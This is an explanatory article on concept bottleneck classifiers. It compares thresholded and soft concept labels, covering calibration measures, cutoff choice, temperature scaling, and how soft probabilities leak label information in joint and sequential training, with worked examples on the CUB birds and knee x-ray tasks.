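# Hard and soft concept labels in concept bottleneck classifiers: what thresholding gains and loses

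## How a concept bottleneck classifier works, and where the choice between hard and soft labels arises

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates which properties from a fixed list the bird has, such as a pointed beak or a striped belly. It then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Researchers call these properties concepts. People choose and name them beforehand, and each is either true or false of a given input. Most image classifiers go straight from pixels to label, so a radiologist who wants to know why such a network graded a knee as severely arthritic gets no explanation in the terms she uses. A CBM would first estimate concepts she knows, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and predict the grade from them. She can read these estimates and change any that are wrong.

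Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name and present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals around 2009, but neural networks that learn the whole path from input to label had since overtaken them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues described how to convert almost any such network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty that trains each unit to match its concept.

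The first step produces a probability for each concept. If the probability of "pointed beak" is 0.6, the designer can pass 0.6 to the second step (a soft concept label) or convert it to 1 (a hard concept label). The soft label preserves how close the estimate was to the cutoff, which the hard label discards. However, it can also allow leakage, where information beyond the true concept values reaches the species prediction through the exact probabilities.

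### From photograph to species

Here x is the photograph, c is the list of its true concept values (0 or 1 for each concept), and y is its true species. A hat marks a prediction, so ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and ŷ is the predicted species. The concept predictor g maps x to ĉ, the label predictor f maps ĉ to ŷ, and the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)).

Suppose a model has three concepts. An image network, g, takes in the photograph, and its last layer outputs one raw score, or logit, per concept. A logit can be any number, and it is positive when the evidence favours the concept and negative when it doesn't. If the logits are 2.2 for "black wings", 0.4 for "pointed beak" and −1.4 for "striped belly", the sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts them to probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20. These need not add up to 1. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards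 Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* that many concepts can be true of the same bird, so each gets its own yes-or-no probability.

The label predictor turns the three numbers into a species. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, it is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the concept entries for each species and predicts the species with the highest sum. It receives no other input from the photograph. This restriction is the bottleneck, and any explanation of the form "a crow, because of the black wings and the pointed beak" depends on it.

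Later designs often represent each concept with a vector of several numbers instead of a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats the version with one sigmoid output per concept as the simplest member of this wider family. The choice between hard and soft labels is also easiest to see in that version.

### The bird photographs

The standard image dataset for testing these models is Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB). In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011), Wah, Branson and colleagues describe collecting 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paying workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to annotate them. They took 28 groups of visual properties from an online tool for identifying birds. These groups contain 312 yes-or-no attributes, including 15 for belly colour.

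Those annotations are noisy. A single worker who was not a birding expert labelled the attributes of each image, and one worker might tick a red belly where another would tick a rufous one. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. For example, if workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph is labelled as having black wings. They then dropped any attribute that held for fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. Most later work on CBMs uses this version.

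The vote makes the concept labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, which matters for nearly every CUB result. A crow whose wings are out of the frame is still labelled as having black wings, and a male and a female of the same species share one set of labels even if they look quite different. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species labels with the labels for individual photographs and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Counting only annotations that the worker had marked as definite raised this to just 84%, so hesitant workers are not the main cause. They attribute the disagreement to invisible body parts, variation within a species that the vote erases, and mistakes by the single annotator.

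Very high concept accuracy on CUB is therefore slightly suspicious, because a network that recognises the species can get all 112 voted labels right with no evidence about the beak or the belly. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original per-image concept labels, without photographs, and the best one reached 37.5% species accuracy, whereas widely used CBMs exceed 70%. The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that those models infer the concepts from the species, since the per-image labels contain errors and a photograph can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label cannot record.

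Caltech warns on the CUB dataset's page that the test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which many networks are first trained. Koh and colleagues' concept predictor started from a network trained on ImageNet. Absolute accuracies on CUB may therefore be somewhat inflated, though comparisons between models that started from the same network should be less affected.

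### Three ways of training the two parts

The training data consist of triples (x, c, y), so training can reduce two errors. The concept loss L_C measures the distance between predicted and true concepts, and the label loss L_Y measures the distance between predicted and true species. Koh and colleagues describe three training regimes.

In independent training, the concept predictor g learns to predict the true concepts from photographs, and the label predictor f separately learns to predict species from the true concepts. Once the model is in use, however, f receives the outputs of g, which may be values such as 0.6, even though f was trained only on zeros and ones.

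Sequential training removes that mismatch. It trains the concept predictor g first, as before, and then trains the label predictor f on g's outputs, so f can adjust to the errors g tends to make.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a single sum over the training examples i and the concepts j:

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The positive weight λ sets how much concept accuracy matters relative to label accuracy. As λ shrinks towards 0, the concept labels stop influencing training and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. As λ grows towards infinity, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, the label loss also shapes g, so the model's version of "pointed beak" can shift a little if that helps predict the species.

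On CUB, with λ = 0.01 for the joint model, Koh and colleagues measured these errors on held-out photographs:

| Training | Label predictor learns from | Wrong species | Wrong concepts (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | outputs of a finished concept predictor | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | outputs of a concept predictor still in training | 19.9% | 3.1% |
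| Ordinary network | no concepts | 17.5% | – |

Joint training closes most of the performance gap with the ordinary network without increasing concept errors. Its drawback appears only when someone tries to correct a concept, which those two columns do not measure.

### Interventions

In an intervention, a person replaces the predicted values of a chosen set S of concepts with their true values while the model is in use, leaving the other predictions unchanged. The label predictor f then runs again on the combined list, and the model needs no retraining. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) write the new prediction as ŷ = f(c̃), where c̃ holds the true value cⱼ for every concept j in S and the predicted value ĉⱼ for the rest.

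Correcting a model's concepts lets users contribute what they know, since many can say what colour a wing is but not which of 200 species has it. Small corrections can also help. On CUB, Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept is associated with a 25% increase in the species error. Espinosa Zarlenga describes another use, in which a radiologist tells the model about a bone spur before it processes the x-ray. This is a hint rather than a correction, and there would be no sensible way to express it in pixels.

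Interventions also let users ask "what if" questions about the model rather than the knee, such as whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis without the bone spur. Koh and colleagues state that an intervention changes a number inside the computation, and that a concept can help predict the label without causing it. For instance, swelling might accompany arthritis even if inducing swelling would never cause arthritis.

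Their main evidence comes from knee x-rays, where the model predicts ten clinical concepts and then a severity grade from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with their recorded values reduced the typical error (root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, not a radiologist, supplied these values from existing annotations, so the result doesn't measure how often a person would supply a wrong value.

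When all ten concepts were replaced with their true values, the independently trained model had the lowest error, although it had done slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its label predictor had been trained on true concept values, which are what an intervention supplies, while those values were unfamiliar input for the sequential and joint models. In one joint model with a very low λ, supplying the true concepts even made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, because its concept units had drifted too far from the concepts for the label predictor to use the correct values properly.

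In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, the soft labels passed to the label predictor are logits, the values before the sigmoid. A logit holds the same information as its probability, since each determines the other, but it makes interventions harder to define because a concept known to be present has a natural probability of 1 and no natural logit. To intervene, they set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent, a choice they call ad hoc. They then trained a joint model whose label predictor takes probabilities. Interventions worked better on it, but its species error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

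Two more details of the bird procedure recur in later papers. Related concepts change together, because reporting that a wing is red also means reporting that it is not black. The "true" values come from the species vote, restricted to body parts visible in the photograph. Koh and colleagues call the resulting gains optimistic because the procedure assumes that the person never makes mistakes and that all members of a species look alike.

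### Three uses of a concept probability

After the model is trained, the designer still has to decide how to pass the sigmoid outputs to the label predictor. Shin and colleagues list three options and treat this decision as separate from the training regime.

A toy example shows the difference between hard and soft labels. The only concept is "pointed beak", and its predicted probability is 0.6. The label predictor is a logistic curve that gives "crow" a probability of 0.9 when the concept is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0.

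- Passing the probability on means evaluating the curve at 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.68 for "crow".
- Thresholding at 0.5 turns the 0.6 into a 1, and the result is 0.90. A beak probability of 0.51 or of 0.99 would have led to the same answer.
- Marginalisation runs the label predictor on both binary values and averages the two results by their probabilities: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

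With many concepts, there are too many combinations of zeros and ones to go through them all, so in practice marginalisation relies on random draws. Shin and colleagues use five per photograph.

"Hard CBM" is a name for two of these options. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024), a hard CBM thresholds: each probability becomes a 0 or a 1 (in a group of mutually exclusive concepts, the most likely one gets the 1), and the label predictor runs once. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez), a hard CBM marginalises, using 200 random draws per prediction. Both papers train the concept predictor and label predictor independently, using true concepts, and give the label predictor only binary values. But the statement that hard CBMs ignore how sure the concept predictor was is true only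 of the thresholding kind, and accuracy figures for "hard" models from different papers may not describe the same procedure. It is safer to call the operations thresholding and marginalisation, and to keep "hard" for the 0 or 1 itself.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the usual measure of how much information a soft label carries, and so of whether it carries more than it should. The mutual information of A and B, written I(A; B), is how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals H(A) − H(A | B), where the entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A before B is known and H(A | B) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward.

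If half the photographs in a collection show crows and half show cardinals, the uncertainty about the species in an unseen photograph is one bit, the amount resolved by a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If "red plumage" is true of every cardinal and of no crow, knowing it determines the species, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. "Has two legs" is true of both species and gives 0 bits. If the label for red plumage is wrong in 10% of the photographs of each species, it gives about 0.53 bits of information about the species, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Some papers report mutual information in nats, which use natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

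The measure also has a conditional form, I(A; B | C), which is the information B adds about A when C is known. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information about the species that the soft labels add to the true concepts. Havasi and colleagues use I(y; x | c), with the photograph in place of the soft labels. This quantity is zero when the concepts capture everything in the photograph that bears on the species, and above zero when the concept set is incomplete.

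## What thresholding discards

Thresholding at 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same hard label, although the first is close to a coin toss and the second is close to certain. It also gives nearly identical estimates, such as 0.49 and 0.51, opposite labels.

Mutual information measures the first of these losses. Suppose a concept predictor gives "pointed beak" a probability of 0.51 for half the photographs and 0.99 for the other half, and the beak is pointed in 51% and 99% of them, respectively. After thresholding, every photograph has the label 1, so the label carries 0 bits of information about the beak or anything else. The soft label carries about 0.27 bits about the beak because it separates the uncertain photographs from the nearly certain ones.

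### Several doubtful concepts at once

The loss matters more when a label depends on several concepts. Suppose a bird belongs to a certain species if and only if five concepts are all present, and the concepts are independent, each with a probability of 0.6. The probability that all five are present is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Thresholding turns each probability into 1, so a label predictor that requires all five concepts will predict the species. It will be wrong in about 92% of such cases, and its input contains no sign that the concepts were uncertain.

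The error can also go in the other direction. Suppose a patient needs a follow-up scan if at least one of five independent signs is present, and each sign has a probability of 0.4. The probability that all five are absent is again 0.6⁵, so the patient needs the scan with a probability of about 0.92. Thresholding turns all five signs into 0, so the classifier predicts that the patient doesn't need a scan.

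Both results depend heavily on the concepts being independent. If the five bird concepts always occurred together, the probability of having all five would be 0.6, and the thresholded answer would be right more often than not. Concepts in CUB probably fall between these two extremes. All photographs of a species in CUB share one set of voted labels, so doubt about several concepts may be doubt between two species, in which case the concepts are right or wrong together.

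Soft labels keep the probabilities used in these calculations. Getting the right answer in the five-concept example requires both these probabilities and a label predictor that combines them properly. A linear predictor with equal weights gets a total of 3 from five concepts at 0.6, the same as from three concepts that are certainly present and two that are certainly absent. In some datasets, the ambiguity of a concept is itself a clue to the label, and thresholding removes that clue.

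### Calibration and how to measure it

All of this arithmetic takes the probabilities at face value. That is reasonable only if they are calibrated, meaning that among all the inputs to which the model gives a concept probability of p, the concept is true in a fraction p of them:

P(c = 1 | ĉ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test set can check this exactly, since few photographs will have a predicted probability of precisely 0.73. The usual remedy, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, adopted as their main measure, is to sort the predictions into bins of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and frequency over the bins, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds. Guo and colleagues compare a model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right.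 For a yes-or-no concept, one can equally compare the concept's probability with how often the concept is true:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | share of bin m in which the concept is true − average probability in bin m |

Here n is the number of predictions and nₘ is the number in bin m. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true value, (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)², and lower is better.

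The following table works through twenty invented predictions for one concept.

| Predicted probability | Photographs | Concept true in | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.65 |

Only the last row is miscalibrated, and it holds a quarter of the photographs, so the ECE is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The squared errors add up to 3.75, which gives a Brier score of about 0.19.

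Thresholding at 0.5 turns the first ten predictions into 0, one of them wrongly, and the other ten into 1, four of them wrongly. If a reader treats these hard labels as probabilities, the ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate, 0.25. This is always true of hard labels, because a probability of 0 or 1 means complete certainty, so each wrong label adds an error of 1 and each right label adds none.

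A low ECE doesn't make a predictor useful. The concept is true in 7 of the 20 photographs, so a predictor that answered 0.35 every time would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing one photograph from another. Its Brier score would be about 0.23, worse than the 0.19 above. ECE also depends on the bin boundaries, since overestimates and underestimates in the same bin can cancel out. To avoid this dependence, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, sort the predictions by probability, keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, and report how widely that total swings.

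### How good the concept probabilities are

The sigmoid function does not guarantee that its output matches a frequency. Training pushes the output toward that match but can overshoot. The usual training loss for a concept that is present is −ln p, which falls from 0.105 to 0.010 as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident, whether or not that confidence holds up on new examples. Guo and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the overconfidence of the large image networks they tested, but they do not claim to have shown the cause. In one network, the probabilities for test images deteriorated during a phase of training, raising the loss, while the classification error on those images fell from 29% to 27%.

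That work concerned final labels. For concepts, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured both ECE and the Brier score. Their baseline is a CBM whose label predictor receives random binary draws from the concept probabilities. They tested it on CUB, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object, with concept labels from an image-text model) and on synthetic data. Because the Brier score of a hard label equals its error rate, their figures for concept accuracy also show what thresholding would do to the score:

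| Data | ECE of soft labels | Brier score of soft labels | Brier score after thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.4% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Synthetic | 22.4% | 28.8% | 38.6% |

The baseline's ECE of 2.4% on CUB is weak evidence of good calibration, because the concept predictor is right about 95% of the time there, and even a model that assigned complete certainty to every prediction would have an ECE of only 5.0%. On the synthetic data, the probabilities are so overconfident that a constant prediction of 0.5 would give a better Brier score (25%). Thresholding still makes the Brier score worse in all three cases.

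Debole and colleagues report large expected calibration errors (ECE) for a standard CBM with full concept annotations, including 0.32 on CUB and 0.38 on Shapes3d, a set of computer-drawn scenes. Yet the model's hard concept labels on Shapes3d are almost perfect, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses, 1 being best) of 0.99. Underconfidence could explain both results. A model that gave 0.62 to every concept that was present and 0.38 to every one that was absent would have an ECE of 0.38 but make no mistakes after thresholding, so its hard labels would be better than its soft ones. Whether this happened on Shapes3d is uncertain, and the 0.32 for CUB is hard to reconcile with the 2.4% that Vandenhirtz and colleagues report. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the difference, because Debole and colleagues' ordinary ECE is close to their bin-free measure on the other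 datasets. Settling it would require scoring both models with the same code.

Averages can also hide cases where the soft label has lost the uncertainty before any thresholding. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show a photograph of a bird for which a standard CBM gives white underparts a probability of 1.00. When they cover the underparts, the probability drops to 0.01. The covered photograph contains little evidence either way, so a sensible estimate would be near the overall frequency of white underparts. A model they trained with a different loss gave 0.53. This is only one example, and when they covered random patches across many photographs, the standard model did tend to become less certain, though mainly about a small subset of concepts.

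The same paper also takes random test photographs and identifies the concept about which the standard model was least certain in each. In the nine photographs shown, that concept's probability was between 0.47 and 0.64. With 112 concepts per photograph, it isn't surprising that at least one falls near the cutoff, but its hard label then depends on a very small difference in the network's output.

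Retraining alone can flip such labels. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained concept predictors on CUB from different random starting points and found that they agreed on 95.7% of thresholded concepts, so roughly five of the 112 hard labels per photograph depend on which training run is used. Some of these may be near-ties at 0.5, while others may be cases where two overconfident networks give opposite answers. Pairing the label predictor from one run with the concept predictor from another lowered species accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but those label predictors received probabilities, so the test doesn't show how much the flips would matter in a hard model.

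Even a well-calibrated probability does not show why a concept label is uncertain. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant review that calls the waiter "efficient, I suppose". A 60% probability that the service was good might mean that the model has seen few such phrases, or that human readers would disagree about this one. Telling these apart requires a model built to estimate concept uncertainty.

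### Where to put the cutoff

A designer who does threshold has to choose a cutoff, and the best choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Say a false positive (reporting a concept that is absent) costs a, and a false negative (missing one that is present) costs b. For a concept with a calibrated probability p, reporting 1 has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and reporting 0 has an expected cost of pb. Reporting 1 is cheaper when (1 − p)a < pb, which rearranges to

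p > a / (a + b).

When both mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5, which also minimises the number of errors. If missing a bone spur is nine times as bad as reporting one that isn't there, the cutoff falls to 0.1. The formula assumes p is calibrated. If a model gives 0.9 to cases that are true 60% of the time, a cutoff of 0.8 will label them all as true.

In a CBM, a concept mistake matters because of its effect on the final label, and this effect differs from label to label. If five independent concepts again have the same probability p, a label that requires all five is more likely than not only when p exceeds about 0.87, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. A label that requires at least one of them is more likely than not once p exceeds about 0.13. No single cutoff suits a model that has to predict both labels, because a concept at 0.6 should count as absent for the first label and present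 for the second, and a single 0 or 1 cannot represent both.

Thresholding at 0.5 tends to miss rare concepts. If a concept is true of 2% of photographs, the odds against it start at 49 to 1, so the visual evidence must be 49 times likelier with the concept than without it to raise the probability to 0.5. Suppose that, out of 1,000 photographs, a calibrated model gives 0.15 to 100 of them and about 0.006 to the other 900. Thresholding at 0.5 labels every photograph 0, which is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 photographs that have the concept, including 15 that were given 0.15. A cutoff of 0.1 would find those 15 but also produce 85 false alarms. If each miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the lower cutoff would reduce the weighted error total from 180 to 130.

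Concepts this lopsided are common. In the four datasets that Debole and colleagues use, only 12% to 22% of concept labels are positive. On CUB the share is 20%, so answering "absent" to everything would score 80% on concept accuracy. In their skin-lesion dataset, where 12% are positive, the fully annotated CBM gives a randomly chosen photograph with a given concept a higher probability than one without it about 91% of the time. But its yes-or-no labels have an F1 score of only 0.65. Thresholding can't explain the whole shortfall, because rarity lowers F1 at any cutoff, but such good ranking suggests that the soft labels hold information the hard ones lose.

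### Temperature scaling

When the probabilities are overconfident, the standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive constant T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective on most of the datasets they tried. It does the following to the three-concept bird from earlier:

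| Concept | Logit | Soft label (T = 1) | Soft label (T = 2) | Soft label (T = 0.5) | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Pointed beak | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Striped belly | −1.4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the hard labels are the same at every temperature, because a sigmoid output exceeds 0.5 exactly when the logit is positive, and dividing a logit by a positive temperature doesn't change its sign. With other cutoffs, the labels can change with temperature. At a cutoff of 0.8, for example, black wings would count as present at T = 1 and absent at T = 2.

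*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only method in a broad family of linear corrections that never changes a classifier's chosen answer. Platt scaling, an older related method, also adds a constant to the logit. Adding −0.5 would lower the "pointed beak" logit from 0.4 to −0.1 and flip its hard label.

Temperature scaling chooses the temperature, T, by minimising the usual training loss on held-out labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is a single best temperature as long as the model gets at least one of these examples wrong. If it gets them all right, which can easily happen with a small sample, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0 and every probability moves to 0 or 1, so in the limit temperature scaling becomes thresholding. They describe a simple safeguard, which is to forbid temperatures below 1.

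A single constant can't fix every pattern of error. In the table of twenty predictions, only the group at 0.9 was wrong. A temperature high enough to lower those predictions to their true frequency of 0.6 would also raise the accurate predictions at 0.1 to about 0.4. The correction also relies on new inputs resembling those used to choose T. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration got worse as the inputs moved away from the training data.

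Recalibrating the concepts with a temperature T does not change any species prediction in a CBM that thresholds at 0.5. In a soft CBM it can change predictions, because the label predictor receives different numbers. Those numbers still contain the same information, since anyone who knows T can recover the original logits. A label predictor trained on overconfident outputs can therefore learn to correct for the overconfidence. A person reading "0.9" has not been trained to do this, and marginalisation does not correct for it either, because it uses the probabilities directly as weights.

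## How soft probabilities carry information that is not about the concept

To a person reading a model's output, concept probabilities of 0.93 and 0.97 both mean that the concept is very likely present, but a label predictor can use the difference between them. If the higher value tends to occur with one species and the lower with another, the label predictor can learn to tell the species apart by it, even when the concept is equally true of both. This is called leakage. Joint training rewards the concept predictor for creating such differences. They also appear in sequential training, which doesn't reward them, because a concept probability depends on much else in the photograph besides whether the concept is true.

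### Joint training rewards leakage

Havasi and colleagues explain the joint case with a classifier that has to separate cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values are (1, 1) for every photograph and don't help to separate them. The table below adds invented probabilities to their example. Half the photographs show cats, and the losses are averages per photograph, in nats.

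| Concept predictor's output | Cats (fur, tail) | Dogs (fur, tail) | Concept loss | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both animals | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.1026 | 0.6931 |
| Shifted by animal | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.1030 | 0.0003 |
| Shifted, then thresholded | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | – | 0.6931 |

In the first row, the label predictor can do no better than give each animal a probability of 0.5, for a label loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. In the second row, it can subtract the tail probability from the fur probability, which gives +0.04 for every cat and −0.04 for every dog. Multiplying that difference by 200 and applying a sigmoid gives the correct animal a probability of 0.9997. The label loss falls almost to zero, while the concept loss, −ln(fur) − ln(tail), rises by only 0.0004. Thresholding turns both animals into (1, 1), so the label predictor can again do no better than 0.5.

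The concept loss hardly changes because the two shifts nearly cancel. Raising one probability p by a small amount ε and lowering another by the same amount increases the loss by about ε²/p². Halving the shift therefore cuts the increase to a quarter, and larger weights in the label predictor can compensate for the smaller difference. The increase would be larger if some tails were out of the frame. If each concept held for only 95% of the photographs of each animal, so that 0.95 was a calibrated estimate, the same shift would add about 0.009 to the loss, which is still small compared with 0.69.

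The shift in the table lowers the total training loss unless λ, the weight that joint training puts on the concept loss, exceeds about 1,500. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for their joint bird model. Real training is less extreme than this calculation suggests, because concept probabilities also vary between photographs for reasons unrelated to the label, and a shift must be large enough to stand out from that variation. A higher λ can therefore reduce leakage by increasing the penalty on these larger shifts.

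The example also shows how leakage spoils interventions. Suppose the model outputs (0.93, 0.97) for a dog, and a user confirms that the dog has fur by setting the first number to 1. This value is correct, but it overwrites the number that identified the dog. The difference changes from −0.04 to +0.03, and the model now gives "cat" a probability of over 99%.

### What jointly trained models pass through the bottleneck

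Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found early evidence that something like this happens in real models. On the knee x-ray task, which has ten concepts, they trained CBMs with only one of the ten. They compared each CBM with an "oracle" that predicts severity from the true value of the same concept. If a CBM predicts severity better than the oracle, its estimate of the concept must contain information that the concept itself lacks. The table gives the root mean square error in the severity grade.

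| Model | One concept (lowest to highest of ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with any one of the ten concepts is nearly as accurate as a joint model with all ten. The clearest case is the tenth concept, whose true value leaves an error of 0.80, while the joint model's estimate of it leaves an error of 0.44. A radiologist who read that unit as a measure of one feature of the knee would be badly misled. This happened even with λ = 1, a hundred times the weight in the joint bird model.

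In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built an artificial task in which one can calculate exactly how well the true concepts predict the label. Each example starts from three independent random numbers, and the model's input is seven nonlinear functions of them. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is positive if at least two of the numbers are. They then trained a CBM jointly, with units for only the first two concepts.

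They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A network that received the true values of the two remaining concepts reached 0.875. No predictor could do better with those inputs, because the label is certain when the two known signs agree but depends entirely on the missing third when they differ, which happens half the time. (The paper puts the highest possible accuracy at about 83%, but the same reasoning gives 75%, which is what the network scored.) The joint CBM reached an AUC of 0.999.

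Information about the missing concept must have passed through the other two units. Indeed, each unit's output predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts are independent in the data. Leakage was weaker but still present when all three concepts had their own units, with each unit predicting the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit, hoping that it would encode the missing concept and that the two labelled units would not. The third unit encoded the concept in only some runs, with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4. The two labelled units still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of nearly 0.7.

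Another approach is to make the units uncorrelated. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, does this and aligns each unit with a concept. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on pictures of the handwritten digits 1 to 6, where the label was whether the digit was below 4. They aligned two units with "is 1" and "is 2" and left out "is 3". A small network could then predict any of the three concepts from any single unit with more than 95% accuracy. Each digit makes up about a sixth of the data, so always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, which makes the result a little less striking. They also chose the run they reported because both concepts had aligned well, which did not happen in most runs.

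Whitening cannot guarantee clean concepts, for two reasons. First, each unit in such a network is a grid of values, and the usual checks use only a one-number summary of it, while the rest of the network receives the whole grid. Second, uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other completely. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then u and u² have zero correlation, yet u determines u². The final weights were also misleading. They were 0.874 on the unit for "is 1" and 0.056 on the unit for "is 2", although the two digits matter equally to the label.

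Concept accuracy often does not reveal this leakage. In the cat-and-dog example, 0.93 and 0.97 are both correct after thresholding, so the leaky model scores 100% on its concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two joint models on the computer-drawn scenes of Shapes3d, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both had perfect concept and label accuracy, to three decimal places. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The first model still got every label right, but the second got only about a third right, even though its concepts were already correct and the intervention changed only their exact probabilities.

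The bird models of Havasi and colleagues show a similar pattern on photographs. Their independent model and their joint model with λ = 0.1 each got all 112 concepts right in about 48% of test photographs, but the joint model identified 82.7% of the species and the independent one only 72.8%. With λ = 0.01, the share of photographs with every concept right fell to 0.1%, while species accuracy stayed at 82.1%. Havasi and colleagues regard this as possible only if the concepts leak. The drop alone is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a single concept that the model always gets wrong would bring this share to zero. The joint model of Koh and colleagues, also with λ = 0.01, got only 3.1% of concepts wrong. The ten-point gap in species accuracy between the first two models is stronger evidence of leakage, because they got every concept right equally often.

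### Sequential training leaks without a reward

In sequential training, the concept predictor is fully trained before the species labels are used, so its training does not push it to encode them. Still, the sequential model tested by Margeloiu and colleagues had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, even though they judged that the two performed much alike. The difference was as large as 0.09, while results varied by less than 0.01 between runs.

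A concept predictor's probabilities can reveal a bird's species even if the predictor was never trained to identify species. Suppose annotators judge by eye whether a bird has a "long beak", meaning one longer than about 3 cm. Two species are equally common, one with 3.5 cm beaks and the other with 5 cm beaks, and annotators tick the concept for 73% of the first and 98% of the second. A concept predictor that learns well from these ticks will output 0.73 for the first species and 0.98 for the second. A label predictor trained on these outputs can then separate the two species every time with a cutoff at 0.9, while the best guess from the ticks themselves is right only about 63% of the time.

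A concept probability reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", as well as which side it is on. It therefore carries information about anything that varies with that distance, which can include features that aren't part of the concept. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of a bird photograph affected the "wing pattern" estimate, the map covered the entire bird in both the joint and independent models. They warn that such maps may be a poor tool for this, but the species-level labels in CUB do make the whole bird useful for predicting the concept. If the maps are roughly right, the probability of a wing pattern also varies with the beak, belly and legs.

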